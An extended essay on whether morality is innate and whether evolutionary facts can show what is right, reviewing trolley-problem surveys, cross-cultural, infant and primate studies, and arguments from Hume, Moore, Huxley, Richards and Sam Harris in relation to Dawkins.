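Dawkins takes his evidence on this point from Marc Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, who put moral dilemmas to volunteers online. Many were versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a woman can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. In a 2007 paper based on about 5,000 people, Hauser and colleagues reported that 85 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only 12 per cent thought it permissible to push the man. Both acts kill one person to save five, and most people could not give a reason that accounted for their different answers.

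Hauser compared this to grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists who follow Noam Chomsky conclude that children are born with a framework that the local language fills in. Hauser proposed a similar inborn "moral grammar". One of its rules would be that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. According to *Early ethics* (2026), researchers have tested the idea on some 200,000 people, though very few studies of such dilemmas have involved children.

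Dawkins was most interested in two of Hauser's results. Hauser had adapted the dilemmas for the Kuna, a small Central American people with little contact with Westerners, replacing trolleys with crocodiles swimming towards canoes. The Kuna's judgments differed only slightly from everybody else's. Hauser also found that the answers of atheists and religious believers did not differ reliably, which Dawkins thought fitted the view that nobody needs God to judge good and evil. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no scripture deals with runaway trolleys, and religious teaching is least likely to make a difference on questions it does not cover. Unbelievers who grew up in a religious country may also have learned much of their morality from its religion.

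In 2010 Harvard found Hauser solely responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated and falsified data in government-funded research. He accepted the finding without admitting or denying misconduct. The three published papers involved were all about monkeys and apes. One, on whether tamarins recognise patterns in strings of syllables, was retracted. Members of the laboratory repeated the disputed experiments in the other two and reported the same results. None of this work concerned the trolley surveys, but the misconduct is a good reason to prefer other people's data where they exist.

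Answers to trolley problems do show a universal pattern. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. The visitors considered the side track, the footbridge and a third version, the loop, in which the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the one worker. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person on the side track (81 per cent on average across countries), less willing on the loop (72 per cent) and least willing on the footbridge (51 per cent).

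The order was the same everywhere, but the 51 per cent figure for pushing the man is four times Hauser's. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Hauser asked what was permissible and the website asked what the man by the tracks should do. The website's visitors were also unusually young, and about a third were college-educated young men. Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of this kind of sacrifice has risen steadily for decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Genes cannot have changed much in that time, so the strength of the feeling against pushing depends heavily on something else.

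Acceptance of the sacrifices also varied with how easily people in a country can make new friends. Where relationships are hard to replace, as in much of East Asia, fewer people accepted any of the sacrifices, and across 23 countries the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this opinion is riskier to hold where friends are hard to replace. If so, part of the variation comes from people's concern for their reputation.

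Awad and colleagues attribute the common order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. The rules behind the order may not all be universal. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports that Russians and Westerners agree on three of them: harm is worse when it is a means to an end, when it results from acting rather than failing to act, and when it involves physical contact. But Linda Abarbanell and Hauser reported in 2010 that rural Maya in Mexico did not think harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, though they did think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end.

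### Seven kinds of cooperation

Trolley problems involve a choice that almost nobody faces. *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) looked instead at what people praise and condemn in ordinary life. Curry's theory, morality-as-cooperation, starts from the different problems that people living together have to solve. It predicts that every society will approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. Bravery and deference are on the list because when rivals display their strength and the weaker gives way, both avoid a damaging fight.

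Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages that showed whether people thought these behaviours good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was from Chuuk, an island in Micronesia, where bravery conflicted with respect for property: people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region of the world.

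Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each of the seven. They again found most of them in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. Their results agreed with the earlier hand-coding, but both studies drew on the same archive of anthropological writing, so any omissions or errors in it affect both.

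Both studies also looked only for behaviour that the theory says people will approve of. That is a fair test of whether any society thinks it wrong to repay favours, but it cannot show how much of morality is unrelated to cooperation. Many societies have strict rules about food, sex, the dead and the gods. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from inventories of acts believed to bring divine punishment, and questions whether the usual lists of universal concerns cover what matters morally in non-Western societies.

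Older surveys that Curry and colleagues summarise show more variation, and some of the values they record are less attractive. In one survey, all ten foraging societies favoured helping relatives, but only five were recorded as treating cheating as a moral offence. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84, and loyalty within the ethnic group in 45 of 86. This is roughly what one would expect if these feelings evolved in small groups. Revenge was prescribed in 48 of 80 societies. Curry and colleagues count it, like gratitude, as a form of reciprocity, and a record of what people approve of has to include both, whether or not revenge is ever right.

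### Accidents and distant wrongs

Societies differ in how much a wrongdoer's intentions affect blame. In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues told 322 people stories about theft, violence, poisoning and broken food taboos, varying whether the wrongdoer had acted deliberately and whether there was an excuse. The participants came from eight small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and from two Western communities, one of them Los Angeles. People in all ten places took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but intentions made a great difference in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the Western tendency to blame people much less for unintended harm may be a fairly recent cultural development.

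This does not mean that anyone fails to understand the difference between an accident and a deliberate act. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by outcomes alone in some situations, so societies may differ mainly in how many situations they treat this way. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people believe incest brings catastrophe on innocent people, even when the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Yet they understand how intention matters to blame, including in cases of incest. They regard the danger to society as a separate and more serious question.

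In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people condemned wrongs less when they had happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of them. Five of the seven societies were small-scale. The finding challenges a related assumption, that people think a real moral wrong is wrong everywhere and always, whatever those in charge say. It fits an evolutionary account, because disapproval is more useful among neighbours than on the other side of the world. It also suggests that the woman who is indignant about a landlord in a distant country is less typical of the species than a Western reader might think.

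### Infants and helpers

Psychologists have looked for signs of moral judgement in infants because they have had little time to learn moral rules. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper. The infants had no preference when the climber was an inert object, which suggested that they were not just responding to upward movement.

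Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber also bounced when it reached the top, and that infants may like bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants preferred the character that had pushed it down. Hamlin replied that the climber in their version did not look steadily towards the top of the hill, so the infants may not have understood that it was trying to get there. Later attempts to repeat the original result had mixed success. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin about the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

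Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents ran the largest test together under the name ManyBabies, and Hamlin took part. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old and were able to use the results of 567. Forty-nine per cent of infants chose the helper, compared with 93 per cent in the original study. When the object on the hill was inert, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half, so either the preference is much weaker than it first appeared, or it develops later, or infants of this age don't have it.

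This result is clearer evidence against the hill experiment than against claims about infants in general. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, cite combined analyses that still find a preference for helpers when the failed replications are included. Their own experiments used a different story, which 141 eleven-month-olds watched as puppet shows over video calls. A puppet lost its ball, and another either returned it or took it away. Infants looked more at the one that returned it. But when a usually helpful puppet misbehaved once after four good acts, the evidence that infants still preferred it was mixed, and when the bad act came first, there was no such evidence. If one bad act in five can disrupt their preference, infants are not yet judging character as adults do. According to the notes to It's Innate's *Episode 32*, a podcast interview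 with Hamlin, she has lately had trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory but not online. Nobody has yet explained this difference.

The boldest recent claim comes from a study of five-day-old babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed newborns two looping cartoons side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. The babies looked at the helping for 46 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. With an inert ball, they showed no reliable preference overall. A second group of 18 newborns gave almost the same result for the social cartoons, but the researchers could not repeat the inert-ball comparison because one of them was moving to another university.

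Newborns have hardly had a chance to learn what helping is, so if the result holds up, learning is an unlikely explanation. But looking longer at something does not mean approving of it. The babies also looked longer at a ball that approached another than at one that moved away, again by 14 to 4, and Geraci and colleagues call this contrast clearly non-moral. Newborns may simply be drawn to things that come together. In the original helping experiment, the whole difference came from the first of two trials. Given the groups of 18 and what happened to the hill experiment, it would be unwise to rely much on this result until other laboratories have repeated it.

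Even a reliable preference for helpers might not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) considers the possibility that infants who see one character help another conclude that the two are close, not that the helper is kind. Infants need to know who cares for whom long before they need to know who is good. Many experiments leave both readings open because they show the same character being helped throughout.

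### Cucumber and grapes

The best-known evidence of moral feeling in animals is a film of an angry capuchin monkey. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained pairs of capuchins to exchange tokens for food. When both monkeys received cucumber, they usually accepted it. When one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to hand over its token or to eat its cucumber, which it sometimes threw at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys objected to unequal treatment. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists only five monkeys for this experiment.

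The rival explanation is that the monkey is disappointed to get a piece of cucumber after seeing a grape, and would be just as annoyed if there were no other monkey there. To tell the two apart, researchers compare trials in which the partner gets the grape with trials in which the experimenter only displays it or puts it in an empty cage. The partner made a difference in some studies but not in others.

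Ritov and colleagues collected the original data from 23 such studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. When a partner was treated better, the odds that an animal would refuse were about 1.3 times as high, but the margin of error ran from just below 1 to 1.7, so there may have been no effect. When better food was on show, whether or not anybody got it, the odds of refusal were about 1.7 times as high, a statistically reliable effect. Ritov and colleagues then compared the trials where better food was on show. The odds of refusal were the same whether or not a partner received it, with a ratio of 1.0 and a margin of error from 0.7 to 1.4. Disappointment therefore fits the data better than a sense of fairness.

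The question is still open for capuchins alone. The same comparison included only 30 of them, and the ratio was 1.4 with a wide margin of error, so it could have missed a real but modest objection to unfairness. Ritov and colleagues also left out experiments on dogs, which have often had positive results, because these measure how long a dog goes on obeying rather than whether it accepts a reward. *Inequity aversion in dogs* explains a further reason for caution about all such experiments. A person who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game leaves the other player with nothing, but a monkey that throws away its cucumber makes the inequality worse, because its partner still has the grape.

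Experiments with helpers and hinderers have given equally mixed results in animals. Bonobos, which are among our closest relatives, preferred the character that pushed the climber down, perhaps because it looked dominant and a dominant friend is useful. Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, showed the same films to 12 macaques, which chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times. The macaques watched the films only about 40 per cent of the time, so they may not have followed the story. The evidence for a preference for kindness looks stronger in chimpanzees. In other experiments they preferred a human who shared food to a selfish one, and *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) reports that chimpanzees and people who watched films of social encounters, from aggressive to cooperative, both favoured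 those who behaved more kindly.

An interest in who is friendly and who is dangerous is therefore probably older than our species. The evidence that other animals mind unfairness, rather than just getting less than they hoped for, is weak. This isn't a serious problem for Dawkins, because his four routes to kindness don't require monkeys to have a sense of fairness. But it does suggest that if human fairness is an adaptation, much of it evolved after our ancestors separated from those of other apes. In that case, we can learn little about how it evolved by comparing species.

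### Why universal does not mean inborn

The evidence from cultures is the strongest of the three kinds, but it is also the easiest to misread. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, and that nobody needs a gene for this. People face the same problem, are clever enough to see what works, and copy one another. Some moral rules may be universal for the same reason. A community that lets anyone take anyone else's food will have constant fights, and sooner or later its members will either invent a rule about property or move in with people who have one. Curry and colleagues accept this. They describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions, including inventions and institutions as well as instincts, so their study of 60 societies did not test whether the solutions are inborn.

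A very old custom could also be universal today without any gene for it. All living people descend from populations that once lived in Africa, and those who left could have taken the custom with them. This is hard to test because customs leave few traces.

Better evidence that a feeling is inborn is that it responds to some ancestral cue in a way that nobody teaches. In 2003 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked American students how wrong it was for a brother and sister to have sex. Students who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex thought it worse, even after controlling for whether the two were genetically related. Selection could have used growing up together as a cue to prevent inbreeding, and the students had presumably all heard the same rule against incest. But the feeling explains only part of the morality of incest. It would not lead anyone to the Malagasy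 belief that a whole community must make amends when a couple commits incest unknowingly.

### Inborn rules or an inborn readiness to learn them

One view is that people are born with some moral content, such as a dislike of unprovoked harm or of being treated unequally. Another, which can be combined with the first, is that people are born ready to notice the expectations of those around them, adopt them, and feel shame or anger when someone violates them. Others, such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz, deny that there are any moral universals that need an inborn explanation.

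Children learn norms quickly. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple made-up game. When a puppet then played it differently, many of the children, especially the three-year-olds, protested and corrected it, although the rule was arbitrary and the puppet's mistake did them no harm. In 2020 Bailey House and colleagues reported on generosity among children and adults in eight societies. Adults' generosity followed what people in their own society thought correct. In all eight, children became more responsive to new norms in middle childhood, when their behaviour also began to differ between societies. The readiness to learn norms therefore looks universal, though how much people give depends on their society.

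In 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues found something closer to inborn content in an experiment with children in seven societies. The children were paired, and one of each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in the United States, Canada and Uganda. Resentment at getting less appears to develop almost anywhere, but unwillingness to take more depends on where a child grows up. This agrees with the simulations of the public goods game, in which agents evolved only a dislike of being worse off than others.

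If children could learn any norm equally easily, it would be puzzling that some norms are so common. Some society might have come to despise gratitude or praise parents for neglecting their children, but Curry and colleagues found none that did. Defenders of the learning explanation can answer that a society with such customs would not last, and that the common norms survived because they work. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, because selection among customs and selection among genes would both favour rules that help people live together.

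People probably inherit a few strong leanings, which are to care for children and kin, to feel concern for those in distress, to take an interest in who helps whom and to resent being cheated. They also inherit a powerful capacity to learn norms, which can extend, redirect or suppress those leanings. Dawkins's case needs little more than the leanings. But he says that they reach modern people through a filter of custom, law and religion, and the evidence from Yasawa, from the children in House's study and from changing attitudes to the footbridge dilemma suggests that this filter shapes much of what people feel is right. If much of what people inherit is a readiness to adopt local rules, a child raised among slave-owners will come to feel that slavery is proper in the same way that another child comes to feel that it is an outrage.

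## Whether facts about evolution can show what is right

The same inborn readiness to learn norms can lead one child to accept slavery and another to hate it, so anyone who thinks that only one of them is right needs something besides that explanation. It is still tempting to look to evolution for it when a feeling is widespread and plainly useful, as anger at cheats is. The argument would go like this:

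1. Human beings evolved to punish cheats.
2. Therefore it is right to punish cheats.

Step 1 is roughly true, allowing for local custom. But a pacifist could accept it and deny step 2 without contradicting herself, so the argument needs another premise:

1. Human beings evolved to punish cheats.
2. Whatever human beings evolved to do is right.
3. Therefore it is right to punish cheats.

The conclusion now follows if the new premise is true. But the same premise makes it right to drive strangers away, because on Dawkins's own account life in small bands produced hostility to outsiders as well as kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of male lions, which tend to kill unrelated cubs when they take over a pride. If men had inherited a similar tendency for similar reasons, nobody would think this excused a man who killed his stepchildren.

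A defender could narrow the premise to behaviour that evolved because it helped people cooperate. That covers punishing cheats, but it also covers raiding, since raiders cooperate with one another. The defender could require cooperation with everybody, but selection did not favour cooperating with everybody, so that standard comes from the defender's own moral views. Choosing the most widespread tendencies does not help, because a great many societies prescribe revenge. Choosing the tendencies that spread our genes would give men a duty to donate to sperm banks. Evolved instincts often conflict, and facts about evolution do not show which to follow. Someone who already has a moral standard for choosing among them can apply it directly to punishing cheats, without the premise about evolution.

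### Hume's gap and Moore's question

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic statement of the problem in the 1740 volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He had noticed that writers on morality would reason about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought" without explanation. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and found it inconceivable that anyone could deduce it from others that were entirely different. Hume thought that moral distinctions came from feeling, so reasoning about facts could not produce them unaided. He didn't conclude that morality was bogus.

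Logicians have found trick exceptions to Hume's claim. In 1960 Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought", but the conclusion is true only because of the part about tea, so it gives no reason to shoot anyone. A careful version of Hume's claim is that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do.

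The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" does not mean "pleasant", because people who know that something is pleasant can still sensibly disagree about whether it is good. By contrast, anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried has not understood the word "bachelor". Moore thought the same test would defeat any attempt to define goodness as a natural property, and he called such attempts the naturalistic fallacy.

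Moore's point about definitions matters because a definition could get round Hume's point about inferences. If "right" meant "what humans evolved to do", the premise missing from the argument about cheats would be true by definition, and the argument would need no moral assumption. But people who wonder whether it is right to act on an evolved dislike of strangers are not confused about what the word means.

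Moore's test doesn't rule out that rightness is a natural property, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to one thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it is. Rightness might turn out to be some natural property too, though it's hard to say what evidence would establish this. The Rebus Community textbook chapter *Evolutionary Ethics* adds that intuitions about moral concepts seem to vary between cultures, so analysing them may reveal only what Western academics mean by goodness. That warning is fair, but it doesn't rescue the premise that whatever evolved is right, which fails because of what it would permit. Accepting Moore's test also doesn't commit anyone to mysticism. Moore believed that goodness was a property outside nature, but someone can agree with him about the definition and still think, like Hume, that morality comes from human feeling.

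### Spencer and Huxley

One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer believed the missing premise because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought in 1879 that evolution was heading towards a goal, the greatest "totality of life", meaning lives that were longer and richer in thought, feeling and action. He thought the most evolved conduct was that of peaceful societies whose members helped one another and supported themselves and their families without hindering others, which is a gentler ideal than the label "Social Darwinism" suggests.

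Natural selection has no goal, and it does not rank living things from less to more evolved. A tapeworm can be as well adapted to its surroundings as a human. Spencer's premise is therefore wrong as biology, and even if evolution did have a goal, people could still ask whether that goal was good.

Thomas Henry Huxley, a zoologist and Darwin's leading public defender, knew Spencer's work well and had read the proofs of his *Principles of Biology*. According to Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, the two later quarrelled over politics. Huxley accused Spencer, who wanted government to do very little, of "administrative nihilism", and Spencer accused Huxley of "ethical nihilism".

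In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford on 18 May 1893, Huxley said that moral feelings had probably evolved, but that "the immoral sentiments have no less been evolved", so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He thought evolution might show how people came by their good and evil tendencies, but could not give them any better reason for preferring the good ones than they had before. In the same way, he said, a complete account of how the sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's conviction that something is beautiful.

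He also criticized the phrase "survival of the fittest" because "fittest" suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and nobody would call that an improvement.

Seth responded to Huxley's lecture the same year in the article *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, writing that its conclusion looked something like a recantation from evolution's "pioneer and prophet". Spencer and the critic Leslie Stephen also replied. Huxley went further than his argument allowed when he said that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process". If nature has no moral authority, the fact that something is natural is no reason to oppose it either, and someone who fought every evolved tendency would have to fight parents' love for their children. Huxley was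 thinking mainly of the struggle in which the strong trample the weak, which is worth resisting because it harms the weak, not because it is natural.

Arnhart (2011), in *The Objective Moral Truths of Darwinian Science*, quotes a 1997 interview in which Dawkins named Huxley as an ally and said that in political and social life people are "entitled to throw out Darwinism" and might prefer a socialist world. Like Huxley, Dawkins was right that people may reject Darwinism as a moral guide, but he exaggerated the separation between morality and evolution. The sympathy that might make people want a socialist world also has an evolutionary origin, as he later argued in *The God Delusion*.

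### Wilson's choice and Richards's rule

In 1975 Edward O. Wilson suggested that it was time for ethics to be taken temporarily out of philosophers' hands and "biologicized". He partly misunderstood moral philosophers, who mostly want to know which moral judgements are justified.

Wilson saw that our instincts conflict. In *On Human Nature* (1978) he wrote that people would have to decide which to obey and which to restrain, and he hoped biological knowledge would guide them. He proposed three main values: the survival of the human gene pool, its diversity, and universal human rights. Most people would accept universal human rights, but biology does not show that they should. Wilson defended rights partly on the grounds that injustice eventually endangers those who profit from it, but this argument does not apply to people who can profit from injustice safely.

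By 1985 Wilson had joined the philosopher Michael Ruse in a more sceptical position. Ruse's *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (2009) opens with their statement that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection". If they are right, no fact about the gene pool can make one moral rule more correct than another.

The historian of science Robert Richards made a more careful attempt to get from evolution to obligation in 1986. Ruse (2017) groups him with Spencer and Huxley's grandson Julian, among those who deny or play down the difference between "is" and "ought". That undersells Richards, who gave detailed arguments and defended them against several critics. Richards restates his case in *Justification Through Biological Faith*. He asks readers to grant that kin selection and group selection made people care about their community, help others in distress at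 some loss to themselves, and approve of those who do the same. He claims that if this is true, moral conclusions follow from it.

Richards's first argument compares moral reasoning to logic. From "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained", anyone can conclude that the road is wet. The rule used here, modus ponens, is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, not an extra premise. He suggests that people also evolved to use a practical rule that takes them from "this act would promote the good of the community" to "I ought to do it". If so, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save it is reasoning validly, and she needs no further premise to get from the fact to the "ought".

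But this only turns the missing premise into a rule. By the same method, a bigot could adopt the rule "from 'he is a stranger', conclude 'I ought to drive him away'", and he might have evolved to reason like that. People would be right to trust modus ponens whatever its origin, because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Richards answers that philosophers justify even logic by showing that it fits what people already accept. He has a point, because every justification has to stop somewhere, but then the moral rule is justified by the judgements people already trust, not by its evolutionary history.

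One critic, William Hughes, objected that hardly anyone disputes the basic rules of logic, whereas people do dispute moral principles. Richards replied with a 1983 study of scientists who had no training in logic. Eleven per cent failed to recognise modus ponens as valid, and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise modus tollens, the rule that lets us infer from a dry road that it did not rain. But Richards overlooked that a few examples would probably convince those scientists of their mistake, whereas a man who cares only for his own tribe may agree about every fact in the case and still refuse to help a stranger.

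Alan Gewirth objected that murderous impulses evolved too, so we can't use evolution to tell the moral impulses from the rest. Richards answered that different selection pressures produced the two kinds, and that altruistic motives cannot lead to immoral acts. The second claim is true only because he counts an act as moral whenever the agent means to help the community. He accepts that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the community's sake could be a very good man. By Richards's rule, the priest's only mistake was to think that the killing helped, and if it had helped, he ought to have done it.

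The rule also does not specify who belongs to the community. Richards says this depends on culture, and that people have learned through inherited traditions and improved reasoning that skin colour, religion and nationality are superficial. That is a good argument for including strangers, but it relies on culture and reason. By his own account, natural selection led people to recognise their kin by similarity and closeness, which tend to exclude strangers.

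Richards's other main argument is that if a creature is fundamentally a certain way, it ought to act that way. Human beings are fundamentally moral, so they ought to act morally. But he grants that evolution also made people selfish and warlike, so calling them fundamentally moral already picks out the good instincts. The word "ought" is also ambiguous. When we say that a kettle that has been on the stove for ten minutes ought to be boiling, we mean only that we expect it to be boiling, not that it is doing wrong if it isn't.

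### Harris and suffering

Sam Harris starts from suffering instead of from what evolved. Harris, in *the science of good and evil*, complains that nearly everyone accepts that science can say nothing about a good life, and that believers shelter behind this when they defend faith as the only reliable source of moral guidance. In *The Moral Landscape* he argues that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures. The landscape of the title has peaks of flourishing and valleys of misery, and an action is better or worse according to the direction in which it moves people. His argument can be written out like the one about cheats:

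1. The suffering of conscious creatures is bad, and their well-being is good.
2. Science can discover what causes suffering and well-being.
3. Therefore science can discover what is right and wrong.

This is much better than arguing from evolution, because step 1 protects outsiders, who can suffer as much as neighbours. Harris asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible, and it is hard to deny that such a world would be bad. But step 1 is a moral premise that nobody discovered by experiment.

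Harris defends the premise by comparing morality with medicine. Humanists UK's *Sam Harris and Richard Dawkins discuss the science of morality* (2011) reports his argument that scientists study health objectively even though it is also a value-laden idea. This shows that a science can be built on a value its practitioners share. But medical research does not settle whether a novelist with a weak heart should rest or finish her book, or whether a hospital with one free bed should give it to the sickest patient or to the one who will live longest.

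Step 3 also needs the assumption that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The writer Kenan Malik attacks this assumption in *On Science, Morality and Being Human*. He asks us to suppose that scientists found one race to be less intelligent than another, and that a cost-benefit analysis proved that enslaving the first would be best for humanity. He hopes that people would still insist on treating everyone as equals. Harris could reply that slavery would never be best for humanity, and he is probably right. But most people who think it is wrong don't believe they need to see the calculation before they condemn slavery.

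In *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award* (2026), an episode of his podcast Making Sense, Harris claims that Hume's distinction between is and ought is a linguistic trick. He compares it to the ancient paradox in which an arrow never arrives because it must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. He asks where guidance about how to live could come from if a complete knowledge of the universe could not supply it.

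Mathematicians answered Zeno's paradox by showing that the infinite series of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on adds up to exactly one. Harris offers no comparable step from "is" to "ought". His question about guidance assumes that values must be a further kind of information, but Hume thought that they depended on what people feel and care about. Two people could agree on all the facts about a famine and still disagree about whether they should help. Harris would like to talk less about "ought", which he suspects is a legacy of religion, and to treat morality as a problem of navigation. But knowing how to reach a destination doesn't settle which destination to choose.

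### What Dawkins now accepts

Dawkins once wrote that "science has no methods for deciding what is ethical", but he later changed his mind. In his 2010 cover endorsement for *The Moral Landscape*, he wrote that he had unthinkingly accepted a "hectoring myth that science can say nothing about morals", and that Harris's book had changed that. *Scientism can't generate moral values*, a 2016 post on a critic's blog, still quoted the earlier statement approvingly as his view.

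Dawkins had some reservations about Sam Harris's book *The Moral Landscape*. When the two discussed it before about 800 people at the Sheldonian Theatre in Oxford in April 2011, Dawkins said he was not quite clear how neurophysiology helped with moral problems that philosophers had long tackled by reasoning. According to Humanists UK, many of the audience members who asked questions were friendly to an empirical approach but doubted that it could do away with moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point when it compares settling moral questions with brain scans to doing mathematics that way.

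Dawkins and Harris returned to the subject in the podcast episode released on 17 June 2026, a recording of an online ceremony that Center for Inquiry's *Register to Watch the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award Presentation to Sam Harris* (2026) had announced for 18 April. Dawkins said that most people think a moral view has to start from "not exactly faith, but a premise anyway", and that Harris's premise was that we have to avoid suffering. After hearing Harris's case against the is-ought distinction, Dawkins said he thought he agreed.

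Dawkins then wondered whether Darwinism could help. He suggested that pain is a kind of "ritualized death" that warns an animal not to repeat something that might kill it next time, which gives suffering an objective, scientific rationale. This explains why pain exists, but not why it is bad. Most people would say that the agony of someone dying of cancer is at least as bad as the pain of a burnt hand, even though it may not be a useful warning. Harris did not take up the suggestion, and replied that well-being need not follow the logic of evolution. His examples were art, science, democracy, and machines that might one day be able to suffer although natural selection had not produced them.

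Dawkins's 2010 endorsement of Harris concerns science in general and does not mention evolution, so it did not end his disagreement with Darwin's view that morality is rooted in evolved human nature, although Arnhart thinks it did. Dawkins can consistently agree with Harris that suffering is what matters and refuse to take his values from natural selection. His idea about pain comes closest to contradicting this refusal, but he offered it as a passing thought. He cannot, however, keep his earlier statement that science has no methods for deciding what is ethical. His remark about premises describes the position better than his agreement with Harris does. Once someone grants that suffering is bad, science can show a great deal about how to reduce it.

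### What evolutionary facts can do

If we grant that everyone's suffering matters equally, facts about evolution can help show which rules people are able to keep. Selection has given parents a strong attachment to their own children, so a rule that required them to care equally for all children would make most of them miserable, and most would break it. Many Israeli kibbutzim, communities founded on equality, once had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents. By the end of the 1990s they had all abandoned the practice, partly because parents wanted their children at home. This doesn't prove that favouring one's own children is right in itself. But a moral code meant to ensure that strangers' children are looked after will probably work better if it relies on taxes and schools rather than on parents loving all children alike.

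Facts about evolution can also help us judge whether a rule leaves people better off. In the public goods game described earlier, fining a single cheat leaves the group 24 units poorer. If he contributes from then on, the group gains 12 units in every later round, so two more rounds make up the loss. Members of a band stayed together long enough for this to happen often, but people who punish a stranger they will never see again may cause a loss that is never made up. Someone who wants everybody to be better off should therefore be wary of anger at cheats, however satisfying it feels. Someone who believes that cheats deserve to suffer may accept the loss, and facts about evolution can't show which of them is right.

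Facts about origins can also suggest which intuitions to distrust. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that people object to pushing the man off the footbridge because natural selection built an alarm against violence at close quarters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a test in which the bystander uses a lever to drop the man in front of the trolley. If people still object, the alarm can't be the whole explanation. Greene and colleagues had reported a similar experiment in 2009. About three in ten people approved of pushing the man, and about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Pushing him with a pole won about as little approval as pushing him by hand, so touch was not what mattered. Greene and colleagues concluded that people object to "personal force", meaning that the killer's own muscles move the victim. But approval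 of using the switch was still well below the 81 per cent who would divert the trolley onto the side track in Awad's survey, which suggests that personal force explains only part of the objection. That part gives us reason to distrust the feeling only if we already think that it makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his own strength or a switch.

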